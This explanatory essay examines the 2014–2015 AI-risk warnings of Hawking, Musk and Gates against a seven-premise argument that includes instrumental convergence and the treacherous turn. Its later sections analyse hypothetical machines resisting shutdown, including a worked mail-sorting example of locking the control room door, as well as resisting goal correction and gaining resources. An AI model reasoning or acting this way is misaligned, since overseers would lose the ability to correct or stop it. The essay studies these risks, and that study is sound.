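# Instrumental convergence, value loading and treacherous turns in the AI warnings of Hawking, Musk and Gates, 2014–2015

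## The argument for AI danger as it stood in 2014

In 2014 and 2015 the physicist Stephen Hawking, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates warned in public that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could endanger humanity. The technical case behind their warnings was an argument, already developed in detail by 2014, about superintelligence, meaning a machine far more capable than any human at nearly every mental task. The argument is that people may one day build such a machine, that it could overpower them, and that unless its makers first solve a hard problem about its goals, it would probably use its power in ways that destroy them, even if it hated no one.

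### Origins

Worry about machines displacing people is older than the computer. Luke Muehlhauser's timeline of the idea in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012, writing as lukeprog) begins with an 1863 essay by the novelist Samuel Butler. It also quotes Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, who in 1951 expected thinking machines to soon surpass human abilities and at some point take control.

The first part of the technical case to take definite shape was an account of how machines could outstrip people. Its best-known version is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on German codes during the war. Good supposed a machine that far surpassed any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine,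 which could design a better one again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion.

Good was hopeful at the time. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* includes his forecast that it would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century. He added a condition that people who quote him often drop, which is that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The filmmaker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, includes the condition and reports that Good later changed his mind. In a biographical note of 1998, Good suspected that "survival" in his opening sentence should read "extinction", because international competition would keep people from stopping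 a takeover by machines. He reached both conclusions without withdrawing his idea of an intelligence explosion, which is some evidence that the idea does not settle whether such a machine would save humanity or destroy it.

Good raised the question of what the machine would do with its power only in passing. In 1959 he wrote that the important thing would be to give such machines the aim of serving people. According to lukeprog, in 1970 he doubted that an off switch would help, since the machine could recommend its own operators and later replace them with robots. He concluded that people should watch the machine's "motivation".

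In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), a paper for the first conference on artificial general intelligence, the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and guard their goals against change, unless their designers counteract the tendency. In a transcript he published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a chess-playing robot that would resist being turned off because it could not play chess while off.

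Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in California, examined fallacies in how people think about AI. In a draft of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky, 2006), a chapter that Oxford University Press published in 2008, he complained that people assume a machine will do something because it could. He also treated the choice of a machine's goals as an unsolved engineering problem.

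The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom then named the parts of the argument. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) stated the two theses about goals listed below as premises 4 and 5, and credited Omohundro's "pioneering" work for the second. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) combined them with the idea of an intelligence explosion and examined at length how one might control the resulting AI. The book came out in Britain in July 2014 and in the United States that September.

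### The seven premises

A final goal is what an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is what it wants only as a means. "Wants" here implies little about the agent's psychology. Omohundro counts a system as intelligent if it takes the actions most likely to accomplish some goal, whatever its inner workings. Yudkowsky compares predicting such a system to riding to the airport with a friend who knows the way. The passenger can predict where they will arrive without being able to predict the turns.

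None of these writers numbered the steps in quite this way, but the technical case comes down to seven premises.

1. Machines far more capable than people are possible.
2. The step from roughly human ability to superintelligence may be fast, because capable machines can design better ones.
3. Such a machine could overpower humanity, even against resistance.
4. Capability does not bring good goals with it. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal (the orthogonality thesis).
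5. Most final goals give a machine reason to survive, to gain resources and to keep its goals unchanged (instrumental convergence).
6. It is hard to give a machine the final goals that its makers intend (the problem of value loading).
7. Testing may not reveal the failure in time, because a machine with the wrong goals may behave well while it is weak and stop once it is strong enough (the treacherous turn).

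The conclusion is that superintelligence would probably be a catastrophe for humanity unless someone solves the problem in premise 6 before it arrives.

Premise 1 does not specify a date. Bostrom thought superintelligence "somewhat likely" to arrive this century, but said his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being near. The support for the premise is mostly a point about scale. Yudkowsky held that the stretch from the village idiot to Einstein, which people tend to picture as the whole range of intelligence, is a small part of the range from amoeba to human. If he is right, it would be odd for the range to end just above Einstein.

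Premise 2 is where the mathematics comes in, such as it is. Bostrom's book treats the speed of improvement as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

The rate of improvement is optimization power, the amount of skilled design effort going into the system, divided by recalcitrance, the difficulty of getting a further gain. While people do the designing, optimization power grows slowly. Once the machine does most of the designing, optimization power grows with the machine's own intelligence, and if recalcitrance stays constant, the result is exponential growth. If recalcitrance instead rises in exact proportion to the machine's intelligence, the two effects cancel and the machine improves at a steady rate. An explosion follows only if further gains get harder more slowly than the designer gets better. Nobody in 2014 knew whether that was so, which is why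 the premise is worded with "may", although Good had written that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow from a machine that can design machines.

Bostrom supports premise 3 by comparing humans with gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas, although humans are neither stronger nor better armed by nature. Yudkowsky answered the common retort that intelligence is no match for a gun by saying that it makes sense only if guns grow on trees. The speed of progress also matters. A project six months ahead of its rivals has a modest lead if progress is slow, but if progress is explosive, that lead could give its machine what Bostrom terms a decisive strategic advantage, enough to shape the future with no rival able to prevent it.

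### Which premises bear the load

A premise is necessary to an argument if the conclusion does not follow from the other premises alone. We can test this by removing the premise and seeing what objections a sceptic could then raise.

Without premises 4 to 7, the argument shows only that people may build, perhaps quite suddenly, a machine that could overpower them. Such a machine could do terrible harm, but it does not follow that it would. Yudkowsky called this mistake the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake, after the argument that because a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. That argument moves from capability to outcome and leaves out motive. His own first example of the fallacy was an argument for AI danger, that a powerful enough AI could wipe out humanity and so people should not build one. His second was that a powerful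 enough AI could invent medicines that save millions, so people should build one. Both arguments start from the same three premises, which do not support either conclusion over the other.

The claim that a machine would overpower people, and not only that it could, depends on premises 4, 5 and 6 together. Without premise 4, a sceptic can say that a machine clever enough to overpower people would also be wise enough to leave them alone. Without premise 5, strange goals could be harmless. Bostrom imagines a machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. Such a machine might do nothing but count, but premise 5 gives it a reason to seek resources beyond the beach.

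Premise 6 is easier to overlook, because premise 4 can seem to cover it. The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and Bostrom warns in a footnote to his 2012 paper that it does not address how easy it would be to give a superintelligence any particular goal. Engineers choose the goals they try to give a machine, so if they could simply write down good ones and install them, the possibility of bad ones would be little cause for alarm. The technical case therefore also needs the claim that good goals are hard to write down, in part because a machine may meet the letter of a goal in a way its makers would reject, which Bostrom calls perverse instantiation.

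A sceptic could grant the first six premises and still reasonably reply that engineers make mistakes with every new technology, notice them and fix them. Bostrom raises a version of this reply, conceding that it might seem incredible for a project to release an AI without strong grounds for trusting it. According to premise 7, however, good behaviour in the laboratory is not strong grounds for trust. Premise 3 also weakens the reply, because a failure that ends in a takeover leaves no chance to try again and so, as Bostrom notes, can happen at most once.

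The argument plainly needs premises 1 and 3, since people can deal with weak machines that have bad goals. It is less clear whether it needs premise 2. If machines improved slowly, engineers would have more time to find faults and rivals would have more time to catch up, so dropping premise 2 weakens premises 3 and 7 but does not obviously refute them.

The philosopher Gregor Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, maps the book's central argument differently. On his map, the takeover rests on premises 3, 4 and 5. Self-improvement is only a reason to take superintelligence seriously, the difficulty of control comes after the conclusion as a problem the danger creates, and the treacherous turn does not appear. This closely follows the order of Bostrom's chapters. But Bostrom's own statement of the argument includes a qualification, that the first superintelligence may have some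 random or crudely simple goal "absent a special effort". A reader who expects that effort to be made, and to be easy, can accept everything on Betz's map without being alarmed. Supporters of the argument seem to have noticed this. When Muehlhauser and his colleague Louie Helm summarised the case in the short abstract of *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, they included the point that it is difficult to specify what people want.

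Bostrom called catastrophe "a plausible default outcome", and he wrote in his preface that many of the book's points are probably wrong. The argument has seven uncertain steps. Someone who gave each step a four in five chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones were, would put the chance that all seven are true at about one in five, which is far from certain but very high for a catastrophe of this size.

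### Two kinds of informed listener

Saying that "people who understand AI" knew this argument in 2014 is ambiguous, because the phrase could mean people who did AI research or people who had read the literature on AI risk.

The two bodies of knowledge had developed separately. Yudkowsky wrote that as of January 2006 he could find no major works on the subject to cite, and virtually no discussion in the technical literature. Omohundro presented his paper at the first meeting of a small new conference, Bostrom published his in *Minds and Machines*, a philosophy journal, and much of the debate took place on the web forum LessWrong. When Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* reached American shops, Yudkowsky's institute, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, announced a LessWrong reading group that would cover about half a chapter a week. Someone who finished such a group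 would know premises 4 to 7 well, but might never have trained a machine-learning system.

AI researchers had a different kind of knowledge. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* describes a field that had spent some twenty years building intelligent agents, systems that perceive and act, and that judged them by statistical and economic standards of good decision-making. Omohundro argued from the same economic standards, so a researcher knew enough to follow premise 5 within minutes of encountering it. But researchers could do their ordinary work without ever encountering it. People building a program to recognise photographs, for example, had no occasion to ask whether it would resist being switched off.

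The groups overlapped. The people Bostrom thanks for extensive discussions include Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook; Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of the founders of the AI company DeepMind; and Elon Musk. But most AI researchers were not on that list, and they heard the public warnings without the arguments behind them. A reader of Bostrom who heard that AI could end the human race could supply premises 4 to 7 from memory, but a researcher who had never come across those premises heard only a claim about power and a conclusion about harm, and had to judge the warning mainly by the systems in the laboratory.

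## What Hawking, Musk and Gates said

Hawking, Musk and Gates gave most of these warnings briefly, in interviews, tweets and answers to strangers' questions, and the press shortened them further. When the editor of Emerj, a business research site, tried to collect Musk's own words, he found that most articles on the subject repeated one reporter's account of another's story. The exact wording matters because a paraphrase can easily drop a premise. Here, a premise counts as stated if someone new to the subject could learn it from the words, and as hinted if only someone who already knew it would be likely to notice it.

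### May to August 2014

Hawking published the longest of the 2014 warnings in May. He wrote it with Stuart Russell and two physicists, the Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek and Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the new Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from powerful technologies. The Independent ran the article under a headline that named only Hawking. The film *Transcendence* prompted the article, and the four wrote that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be "potentially our worst mistake in history".

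On premise 1, they wrote that no physical law prevents particles from being arranged to compute better than a human brain does. On premise 2, they cited Good's 1965 idea that machines could repeatedly improve their own design. On premise 3, they wrote that such a machine might outsmart financial markets, out-invent researchers, manipulate leaders and develop weapons that people could not understand.

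They wrote that the short-term effects of AI depend on who controls it, but "the long-term impact depends on whether it can be controlled at all". A reader of Bostrom would recognise premise 6 behind that sentence, but a newcomer would not learn from it why control might be difficult, or why an uncontrolled machine would do harm. The article's main analogy does not explain this either. If an alien civilisation sent word that it would arrive in a few decades, they wrote, humanity would surely prepare, yet it was hardly preparing for AI. They did not say what the aliens or the machine would intend, and they called AI potentially the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity. They also named four institutes that studied the problem, including Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's, where a curious reader could look for more.

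Musk was less formal. On 17 June he told the business channel CNBC that he had invested in two AI companies, DeepMind and Vicarious, to keep an eye on the technology. When the hosts were surprised to hear him call it dangerous, he brought up the *Terminator* films. He explained, as quoted in Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*, that the people who built the AI in the film "didn't expect" what they got, which hints at premise 6. Asked what could be done, he said he did not know, but that "there are some scary outcomes". When a host suggested escaping to Mars, Musk replied, "The A.I. will chase us there pretty quickly" (quoted in the LessWrong post *Elon Musk interested in AI safety*), but he did not explain why an AI would do so.

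In early August Musk posted two tweets. The first recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and warned, "We need to be super careful with AI. Potentially more dangerous than nukes." The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018) reproduces it with a time stamp of 10:33 pm on 2 August. Other copies are dated 3 August, presumably because of time zones. In the second, he hoped that humans were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", but said it was "increasingly probable" that they were. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer's main system and is then no longer needed. The tweet therefore states premise 1 and suggests that people might become superfluous, but not that they would die. Musk gave no reasons himself but referred his followers to books that did. Besides *Superintelligence*, he recommended James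 Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over*.

### October to December 2014

Musk came closest to describing a mechanism that year in a conversation with the writer Walter Isaacson at *Vanity Fair* magazine's New Establishment Summit in San Francisco. Sources disagree about the date. IBTimes, in *Elon Musk* (2014), puts the talk on Wednesday 8 October, while Emerj puts it on 6 October and says the video followed on the 8th. The later date is more likely. The 8th was a Wednesday, and Geier (2014), in *Elon Musk says your spam filter might kill you*, covered the talk for Fortune on the morning of the 9th. IBTimes was also reporting the event as news, whereas Emerj compiled its list afterwards.

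More importantly, the sources also differ about how the exchange went. IBTimes and Geier both print one continuous remark, in which Musk says that nobody realises how quickly AI is advancing, particularly if a machine is improving itself, and that it will have "a very bad effect" if its utility function is detrimental to humanity. (A utility function scores outcomes by how well they serve the machine's final goal.) In Emerj's version, Musk says that machine intelligence is advancing faster than almost anyone realised, someone asks him why that is dangerous, and the rest is his answer. If Emerj is right, the questioner noticed that speed alone does not explain harm, and Musk supplied part of the missing explanation.

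His example was a machine that is meant to get rid of spam email and decides that "the best way of getting rid of spam is getting rid of humans". The audience laughed. The example loosely illustrates premise 4, because the machine would combine great intelligence with a trivial goal, and premise 6, because it would carry out its instructions in a way its makers would hate. Musk did not make either point explicitly. Isaacson asked whether Musk might be reading too much science fiction, and Musk said he probably was.

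On 24 October, at a centennial symposium of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) aeronautics and astronautics department, Musk suggested that AI might be humanity's "biggest existential threat". *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'* (Kedmey, 2014) quotes him as saying, "With artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon." He added that in all the stories about summoning demons, the man with the pentagram and the holy water is sure he can control the demon, and it does not work out. He also asked for some national and international regulatory oversight so that "we don't do something very foolish".

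The image conveys that precautions can fail, but it misleads about why. A demon is malicious before anyone summons it, whereas in the technical argument the machine needs no malice and gets its goals, directly or by accident, from the people who build it. This statement perhaps comes nearest to premise 7 of any in these two years, because the man in the story is confident and wrong. But he is confident because of the holy water, while the makers in a treacherous turn are confident because their machine has behaved well, which Musk's demon never does.

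In November a comment by Musk appeared on Edge, a website where scientists and writers publish essays, under a piece featuring the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, but it soon disappeared. SlashGear's *Elon Musk's Private Warning On AI* attributes this to a misunderstanding about whether the comment was private, and TechRadar's *Elon Musk warns technology could kill us in five years* confirms that Musk wrote it and sent it by email. He wrote that people without direct exposure to groups like DeepMind had "no idea how fast" AI was progressing, and that there was a risk of "something seriously dangerous" happening within five years, or ten at most. The technical case does not depend on such a date, and readers could not check Musk's estimate because it relied on access they did not have.

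The rest of the comment is closer to the technical case. Musk wrote that the leading AI companies recognise the danger but believe they can "shape and control the digital superintelligences" and keep "bad ones" from escaping into the internet. He added, "That remains to be seen." He hints at premise 4 by allowing that a superintelligence can be bad, since this means intelligence does not guarantee good goals. He hints at premise 6 by doubting that companies can shape these machines. Musk did not intend the email for publication, so it is some evidence that his private view was more like Bostrom's than his remark about the demon suggests.

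Hawking's best-known sentence on AI followed on 2 December, in reply to a question about his speech system, which Intel had just rebuilt with help from the keyboard company SwiftKey. According to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, he said that the primitive forms of AI developed so far had proved very useful, but that "the development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race". He reasoned that full AI would "take off on its own" and redesign itself at an ever increasing rate, and that humans, limited by slow biological evolution, "couldn't compete, and would be superseded".

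These sentences contain premises 1 to 3 and nothing about goals. Hawking's only link between the machine's power and the end of the human race is the word "superseded", but a more capable rival can supersede people without killing them. Rollo Carpenter, the creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, took a different view in the same BBC report. He thought that people could not know whether a machine cleverer than they are would help them infinitely, sideline them or conceivably destroy them. Everything Hawking told the BBC about the machine's abilities is compatible with all three outcomes.

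### January to October 2015

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter on AI. Hawking and Musk signed it, Musk among the first, and so did many AI researchers, including Russell, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Yann LeCun of Facebook. Musk also gave the institute $10 million for research on AI safety. The letter is mild and doesn't mention superintelligence or extinction. It recommends research to make increasingly capable AI "robust and beneficial", and the line closest to the technical case is "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reproduces that line in a reader's question.

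The attachment, a document on research priorities that Russell and Tegmark helped to draft, gives the reasons. Citing Omohundro and Bostrom, it includes the part of premise 5 about a machine's reason to avoid being switched off. It illustrates premise 6 with a robot vacuum cleaner whose goal is to clean up as much dirt as possible, so it dumps its dirt and cleans it up again. Someone who read only the letter would have missed both premises. Russell and Tegmark, two of the four people behind the Independent article, therefore certainly knew premise 5 by January 2015. Russell probably already knew it when they wrote the article, given his discussions with Bostrom.

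Gates came to the subject later and changed his mind about it. In May 2013 he told an Australian television audience that matching human judgement would take at least five times as long as the futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted, and that the problem was solvable. Emerj's *All Bill Gates' Artificial Intelligence Quotes* includes that exchange and his answer of 28 January 2015 to a Reddit user who asked how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be. "I am in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence," Gates wrote. He expected that machines would at first do many jobs without being superintelligent, which should be positive if people managed it well, but that a few decades later their intelligence would be "strong enough to be a concern". He agreed with Musk and some others, and did not understand "why some people are not concerned".

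Gates gives no mechanism in this answer. He mentions only how strong the machine's intelligence is, and the only support he offers is his agreement with Musk, who had mostly not given reasons either. He had said more in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy that appeared a week earlier, on 21 January. A LessWrong post, *Bill Gates: problem of strong AI with conflicting goals*, quotes his reply to Levy's question about AI. Gates distinguished the loss of jobs from a longer-term problem, which was that strong AI might control resources and have goals "somehow conflicting with the goals of human systems". He did not explain how the goals would conflict, but resources and conflicting goals are the subjects of premises 4 and 5. He also said that he did not want to stop AI or slow it down.

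Engadget's *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI* reported the two answers together, but the Reddit answer got most of the attention. Emerj catalogued Gates's statements to go beyond what its editor called the "overused Reddit blurb", but the catalogue does not include the Levy interview.

Gates and Musk discussed AI on 29 March 2015, when Robin Li, head of the Chinese technology company Baidu, interviewed them together at the Boao Forum for Asia, a conference in southern China. Liu (2015) reported the session that day in *Tech tycoons' take on innovation in BFA*. Musk compared AI to nuclear research, where "releasing the energy is easy; containing that energy safely is very difficult", and wanted vastly more effort to go into safety than into advancing AI. *Bill Gates and Elon Musk on the "Huge Challenge" of Artificial Intelligence* (2015), from CSER, a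 Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, also quotes his reason, that AI could be "catastrophically bad" if there were an equivalent of a nuclear meltdown. This again hints at premise 6, because it makes safety the difficult part. But a reactor has no goals, and the comparison doesn't explain what would make a machine hard to contain.

Gates said that his view was no different and recommended Bostrom's book. He also gave his own argument for premise 2. 33rd Square's *Bill Gates and Elon Musk Discuss Superintelligence and More* (2015) quotes it at length. He said that evolution has given people a general-purpose learning algorithm, but it runs on a very slow computer that has little memory and can send data to other computers only through "this funny mouth thing", and each new person has to start again from nothing. He argued that once engineers put such an algorithm into silicon,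 these limits would all disappear at once and the machine could also read everything on the internet, so it would reach a superhuman level almost immediately.

This argument differs from Good's because the machine does not need to redesign itself. It is also compatible with the slower timetable in Gates's Reddit answer, because decades might pass before anyone finds the algorithm. But it covers only the machine's capability. Gates went on to ask of people who were not worried, "How can they not see what a huge challenge this is?" Someone who had heard only his argument could accept that the machine would arrive suddenly and still not see why it would be hostile or indifferent to people. Tegmark (2015), in *Gates & Musk discuss AI*, reports that Gates also called the Future of Life Institute's new research programme "absolutely fantastic".

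In a short CNN interview that September, Musk said people would notice a robot that walked and talked like a person, but not "a huge server bank in a dark vault somewhere" with an intelligence potentially far greater than a human's and access to every networked camera and microphone. This illustrates premise 3 more usefully than the *Terminator* films do, although it does not include a motive either.

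In October 2015, Hawking told Reddit users that "the real risk with AI isn't malice but competence." He argued that a superintelligent AI will be extremely good at accomplishing its goals, and that people are in trouble if those goals do not match theirs. He compared humanity to ants whose anthill is about to be flooded by a hydroelectric project, run by someone who has nothing against ants.

In reply to two other questions, Hawking stated premises 4 and 5 almost as they appear in the technical literature. He wrote that an AI designed by people "can in principle have any drives or goals". But "as emphasized by Steve Omohundro", an extremely intelligent one will probably develop a drive to survive and acquire more resources as a step towards whatever goal it has, and this can cause problems for the humans whose resources it takes. His version of premise 5 leaves out the third part, the machine's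 reason to keep its goals unchanged, so a reader might suppose that the makers could simply correct a bad goal once they noticed it.

Hawking also wrote that it might take decades to work out how to create "beneficial intelligence", and that research should start now rather than the night before someone switches on the first strong AI. He suggested that the task may be hard but did not say why, so he hinted at premise 6 without stating it. He was more cautious about timing than Musk had been on Edge, and told readers not to trust anyone who claimed to know whether human-level AI would arrive in their lifetime. He repeated the idea of an intelligence explosion, which might produce machines whose intelligence exceeds ours by more than ours exceeds that of snails.

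Ten months earlier, Hawking had described to the BBC humans losing a race because they evolve slowly, which sounds like competition between species. His emphasis was now nearly the reverse. He agreed with a biologist that people should not assume an AI would have an evolved creature's goals, and he explained the danger without that assumption.

### The statements and the seven premises

The table sets each statement against the premises, with the open letter included and its attachment left out.

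| Statement | 1. Superintelligence is possible | 2. The step may be fast | 3. It could overpower humanity | 4. Orthogonality thesis | 5. Instrumental convergence | 6. Value loading is hard | 7. Treacherous turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawking and co-authors, Independent, May 2014 | stated | stated | stated | absent | absent | hinted | absent |
| Musk, CNBC, June 2014 | hinted | absent | hinted | absent | absent | hinted | absent |
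| Musk, tweets, August 2014 | stated | absent | hinted | absent | absent | absent | absent |
| Musk, *Vanity Fair* summit, October 2014 | stated | stated | hinted | hinted | absent | hinted | absent |
| Musk, MIT, October 2014 | hinted | absent | hinted | absent | absent | hinted | absent |
| Musk, Edge comment, November 2014 | stated | hinted | hinted | hinted | absent | hinted | absent |
| Hawking, BBC, December 2014 | stated | stated | stated | absent | absent | absent | absent |
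| Open letter, January 2015 | absent | absent | absent | absent | absent | hinted | absent |
| Gates, Levy interview, January 2015 | hinted | absent | hinted | hinted | hinted | absent | absent |
| Gates, Reddit, January 2015 | stated | absent | hinted | absent | absent | absent | absent |
| Gates and Musk, Boao, March 2015 | stated | stated | hinted | absent | absent | hinted | absent |
| Musk, CNN, September 2015 | stated | absent | hinted | absent | absent | absent | absent |
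| Hawking, Reddit, October 2015 | stated | stated | hinted | stated | stated | hinted | absent |

Broadly, the warnings of 2014 gave premises 1 to 3, Gates offered no mechanism, Hawking supplied one in October 2015, and nobody mentioned premise 7. The first point describes Hawking better than Musk. Hawking's two texts of 2014 are the only ones in the table that state premise 3. Musk usually called AI dangerous without saying how a machine would get the better of people, and he stated premise 2 only once that year.

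Five of the seven 2014 statements go beyond premise 3 by hinting at premise 6, though none of the seven states premises 4, 5 or 6. That count is generous, because it includes every doubt about whether people could control the machine, and control can fail for reasons unrelated to the machine's goals. A stricter count would include only the spam example, the Edge comment and perhaps the remark about *Terminator*. One of these got a laugh, and Musk had not meant another to be public.

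The summary fairly describes Gates's Reddit answer but overlooks the mechanism he had hinted at the week before. Hawking did state premises 4 and 5, but 17 months after the Independent article and without part of premise 5. As the last column shows, a listener who relied on these three men would have had no reason to think that a dangerous machine might pass its tests.

### Later statements

The three later repeated or extended some of these premises, but they did not add premise 7 in their best-known statements. Hawking's last book, *Brief Answers to the Big Questions*, published in 2018 after his death, includes the passage about competence and the ants. In *The Age of AI has Begun*, in March 2023, Gates asked what would happen if a superintelligence's goals conflicted with humanity's interests, but did not explain why they might. By August 2026 he had written, in *Guest essay*, that AI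 systems "already occasionally act in ways their designers didn't intend", which supports premise 6, although he gave far more space to jobs and to people who misuse AI. He had also reconsidered slowing AI development. According to Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026), he would now probably support a credible plan to do so worldwide, though he did not expect one. Musk developed his own view on value loading. According to *Elon Musk on AGI Safety, Superintelligence, and Neuralink (2024)*, a summary of his March 2024 interview with the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, he argued that the way to make AI safe is to train it to be truthful and never force it to lie. When they spoke again in December 2025, they mainly discussed a "bumpy" transition to abundance, according to Stellar Moments' *Elon Musk on AGI, the Singularity, and Why China May Win* (2026).

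## Instrumental convergence: why a machine without malice might still resist us

Premises 1 to 3 do not explain why a machine built to do an ordinary job would come into conflict with people. According to premise 5, the reason lies in the means a machine would use, whatever its final goal. The machine will usually do better at that goal if it keeps running, keeps the same goal, becomes more capable and has more resources.

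### The thesis

Bostrom's thesis is that attaining certain instrumental goals makes an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations. Many intelligent agents, he concludes, will therefore probably pursue those instrumental goals.

However, an agent will not necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful. The philosopher Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, yet he is not at all likely to try to become one, because the attempt would take time he values more and would probably fail. Another philosopher, Thorstad (2026), adds in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the case for catastrophe needs a stronger claim, that agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He writes that money would serve many of his goals, but it does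 not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

Omohundro called the tendencies to pursue these instrumental goals "drives". Bostrom dislikes the word because it suggests an inner tug that willpower may resist. He notes that nobody has a drive to fill out a tax return, but most people have good reason to, because it avoids trouble that would interfere with much else they want.

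### Four instrumental goals

The argument for self-preservation is the shortest. A machine cannot pursue its goal while it is off, as the earlier example of the chess robot showed. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reported that his nine-year-old nephew could explain this to friends, and that adults in his lecture audiences had stood up, red in the face, to dispute it. Bostrom adds that the argument holds only if the goal extends some way into the future. He also observes that software can copy itself, so a machine may have little reason to protect any particular copy as long as some copy keeps pursuing the goal.

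For this reason he considers goal preservation more fundamental than survival. A machine judges its possible futures by the goal it has now, and a later version with a different goal would work towards something else. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess robot that someone wants to reprogram to play checkers as well. The robot would resist because the change would make it play less chess. This reasoning applies only to final goals, since any competent agent revises its instrumental goals as it learns.

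There are exceptions. A machine that badly needed resources might agree to change its goals in exchange for them. Bostrom adds that a machine might adopt promise-keeping as a final goal, and let others verify this, to win partners who would not otherwise trust it. But the machine itself would choose these changes. If its makers gave it the wrong goal by mistake, it would have a reason to stop them from correcting that goal, which is the part of premise 5 that Hawking left out.

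Self-improvement follows from the same kind of reasoning. A machine that makes its own algorithms more efficient will do better at its goal for as long as it runs. Omohundro doubted that engineers could easily stop a machine from improving itself. If they denied a capable machine access to its own code, it would treat the barrier as a problem to solve. If they gave it an aversion to altering itself, it might build a separate program to do the forbidden computations.

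He also expected self-improving machines to make their preferences consistent. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis can travel in circles, spending time and energy without ending up better off. According to a theorem of economics, an agent that is immune to all such losses behaves as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function. Bostrom is less sure that machines would do this, because an agent that never meets anyone who exploits its inconsistencies loses little by them, and thinking uses resources. The larva of the sea squirt, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. Bostrom expects an agent to have a very strong reason to improve itself in one special case, when it has open-ended goals and is in a position to become the first superintelligence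 and shape the future as it prefers.

Lastly, almost any goal is easier to achieve with more space, time, matter and energy, and Omohundro warned that a machine would have no built-in concern for anyone it hurt in getting them. Even a modest goal could give a machine a reason to seek more resources. Bostrom's example is a machine whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use further resources to keep checking that there really are 32, as long as each check made it slightly more certain and it had no better use for them. But Bostrom adds that a machine with no easy way of obtaining resources might not find the effort worthwhile, and that a machine whose rivals already held everything within reach might have no opportunity.

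### Malice, instinct and consciousness

This reasoning doesn't require the machine to have any attitude towards people. A malicious machine would go out of its way to make people suffer, but the machine in Bostrom's argument harms them only where they have something it can use or might interfere with it, and it would help them just as readily if that served its goal better. Hawking makes the same point with his comparison to the ants. Finding no hostility in a machine is therefore not much reassurance.

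The argument also does not rely on a survival instinct. Evolution made people and other animals value their own lives for their own sake, but a machine need not be the product of any such process. Critics who asked why a machine would want anything often had this difference in mind. But an instrumental reason to survive does not come from evolution and, unlike an instinct, lasts only as long as survival is useful. A chess robot that could bring about more chess by destroying itself would have an instrumental reason to do so.

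The argument does not require consciousness either, only a system that predicts the results of its possible actions and picks the one that scores best. This is still a substantial requirement. Gallow remarks that most technology works without anything we would call a desire, and asks why clever technology should be different. He sets this doubt aside to examine the rest of the argument, but a reader who shares it can reject premise 5 at the start.

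### A mail-sorting machine

A small calculation shows how the argument works. Suppose a mail-sorting machine scores 100 points if it finishes the job and nothing if someone switches it off first, and there is a 10 percent chance that someone will. The machine can prevent this, say by locking the control room door, but the effort takes 2 points off its score.

If the machine leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90 points. If it locks the door, its score is 100 − 2 = 98. A machine that maximizes its expected score therefore locks the door. It does so without fear of being off, which is worth zero to it, or malice toward the person outside, whose wishes are not part of the calculation.

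The result depends on several assumptions, and changing any one of them can reverse it.

| Version of the machine | Expected score if it leaves the switch alone | Expected score if it locks the door | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 90 | 98 | locks the door |
| Its goal counts 15 points against it for defying people, in place of the cost of 2 | 90 | 85 | leaves the switch alone |
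| It wants the mail sorted by anyone, and a replacement would finish the job | 100 | 98 | leaves the switch alone |
| It earns 1 point an hour and counts only the next hour | 0.9 | −1 | leaves the switch alone |
| It thinks people would switch it off only if finishing would do harm, worth −50 | 90 | 83 | leaves the switch alone |

Preventing the shutdown is worthwhile whenever doing so loses the machine fewer than 10 points, the 10 percent chance multiplied by the 100 points at stake. Engineers could try to discourage defiance by deducting points for it. But they would have to define defiance to cover locked doors, hidden copies and everything else a capable machine might think of, which is part of premise 6.

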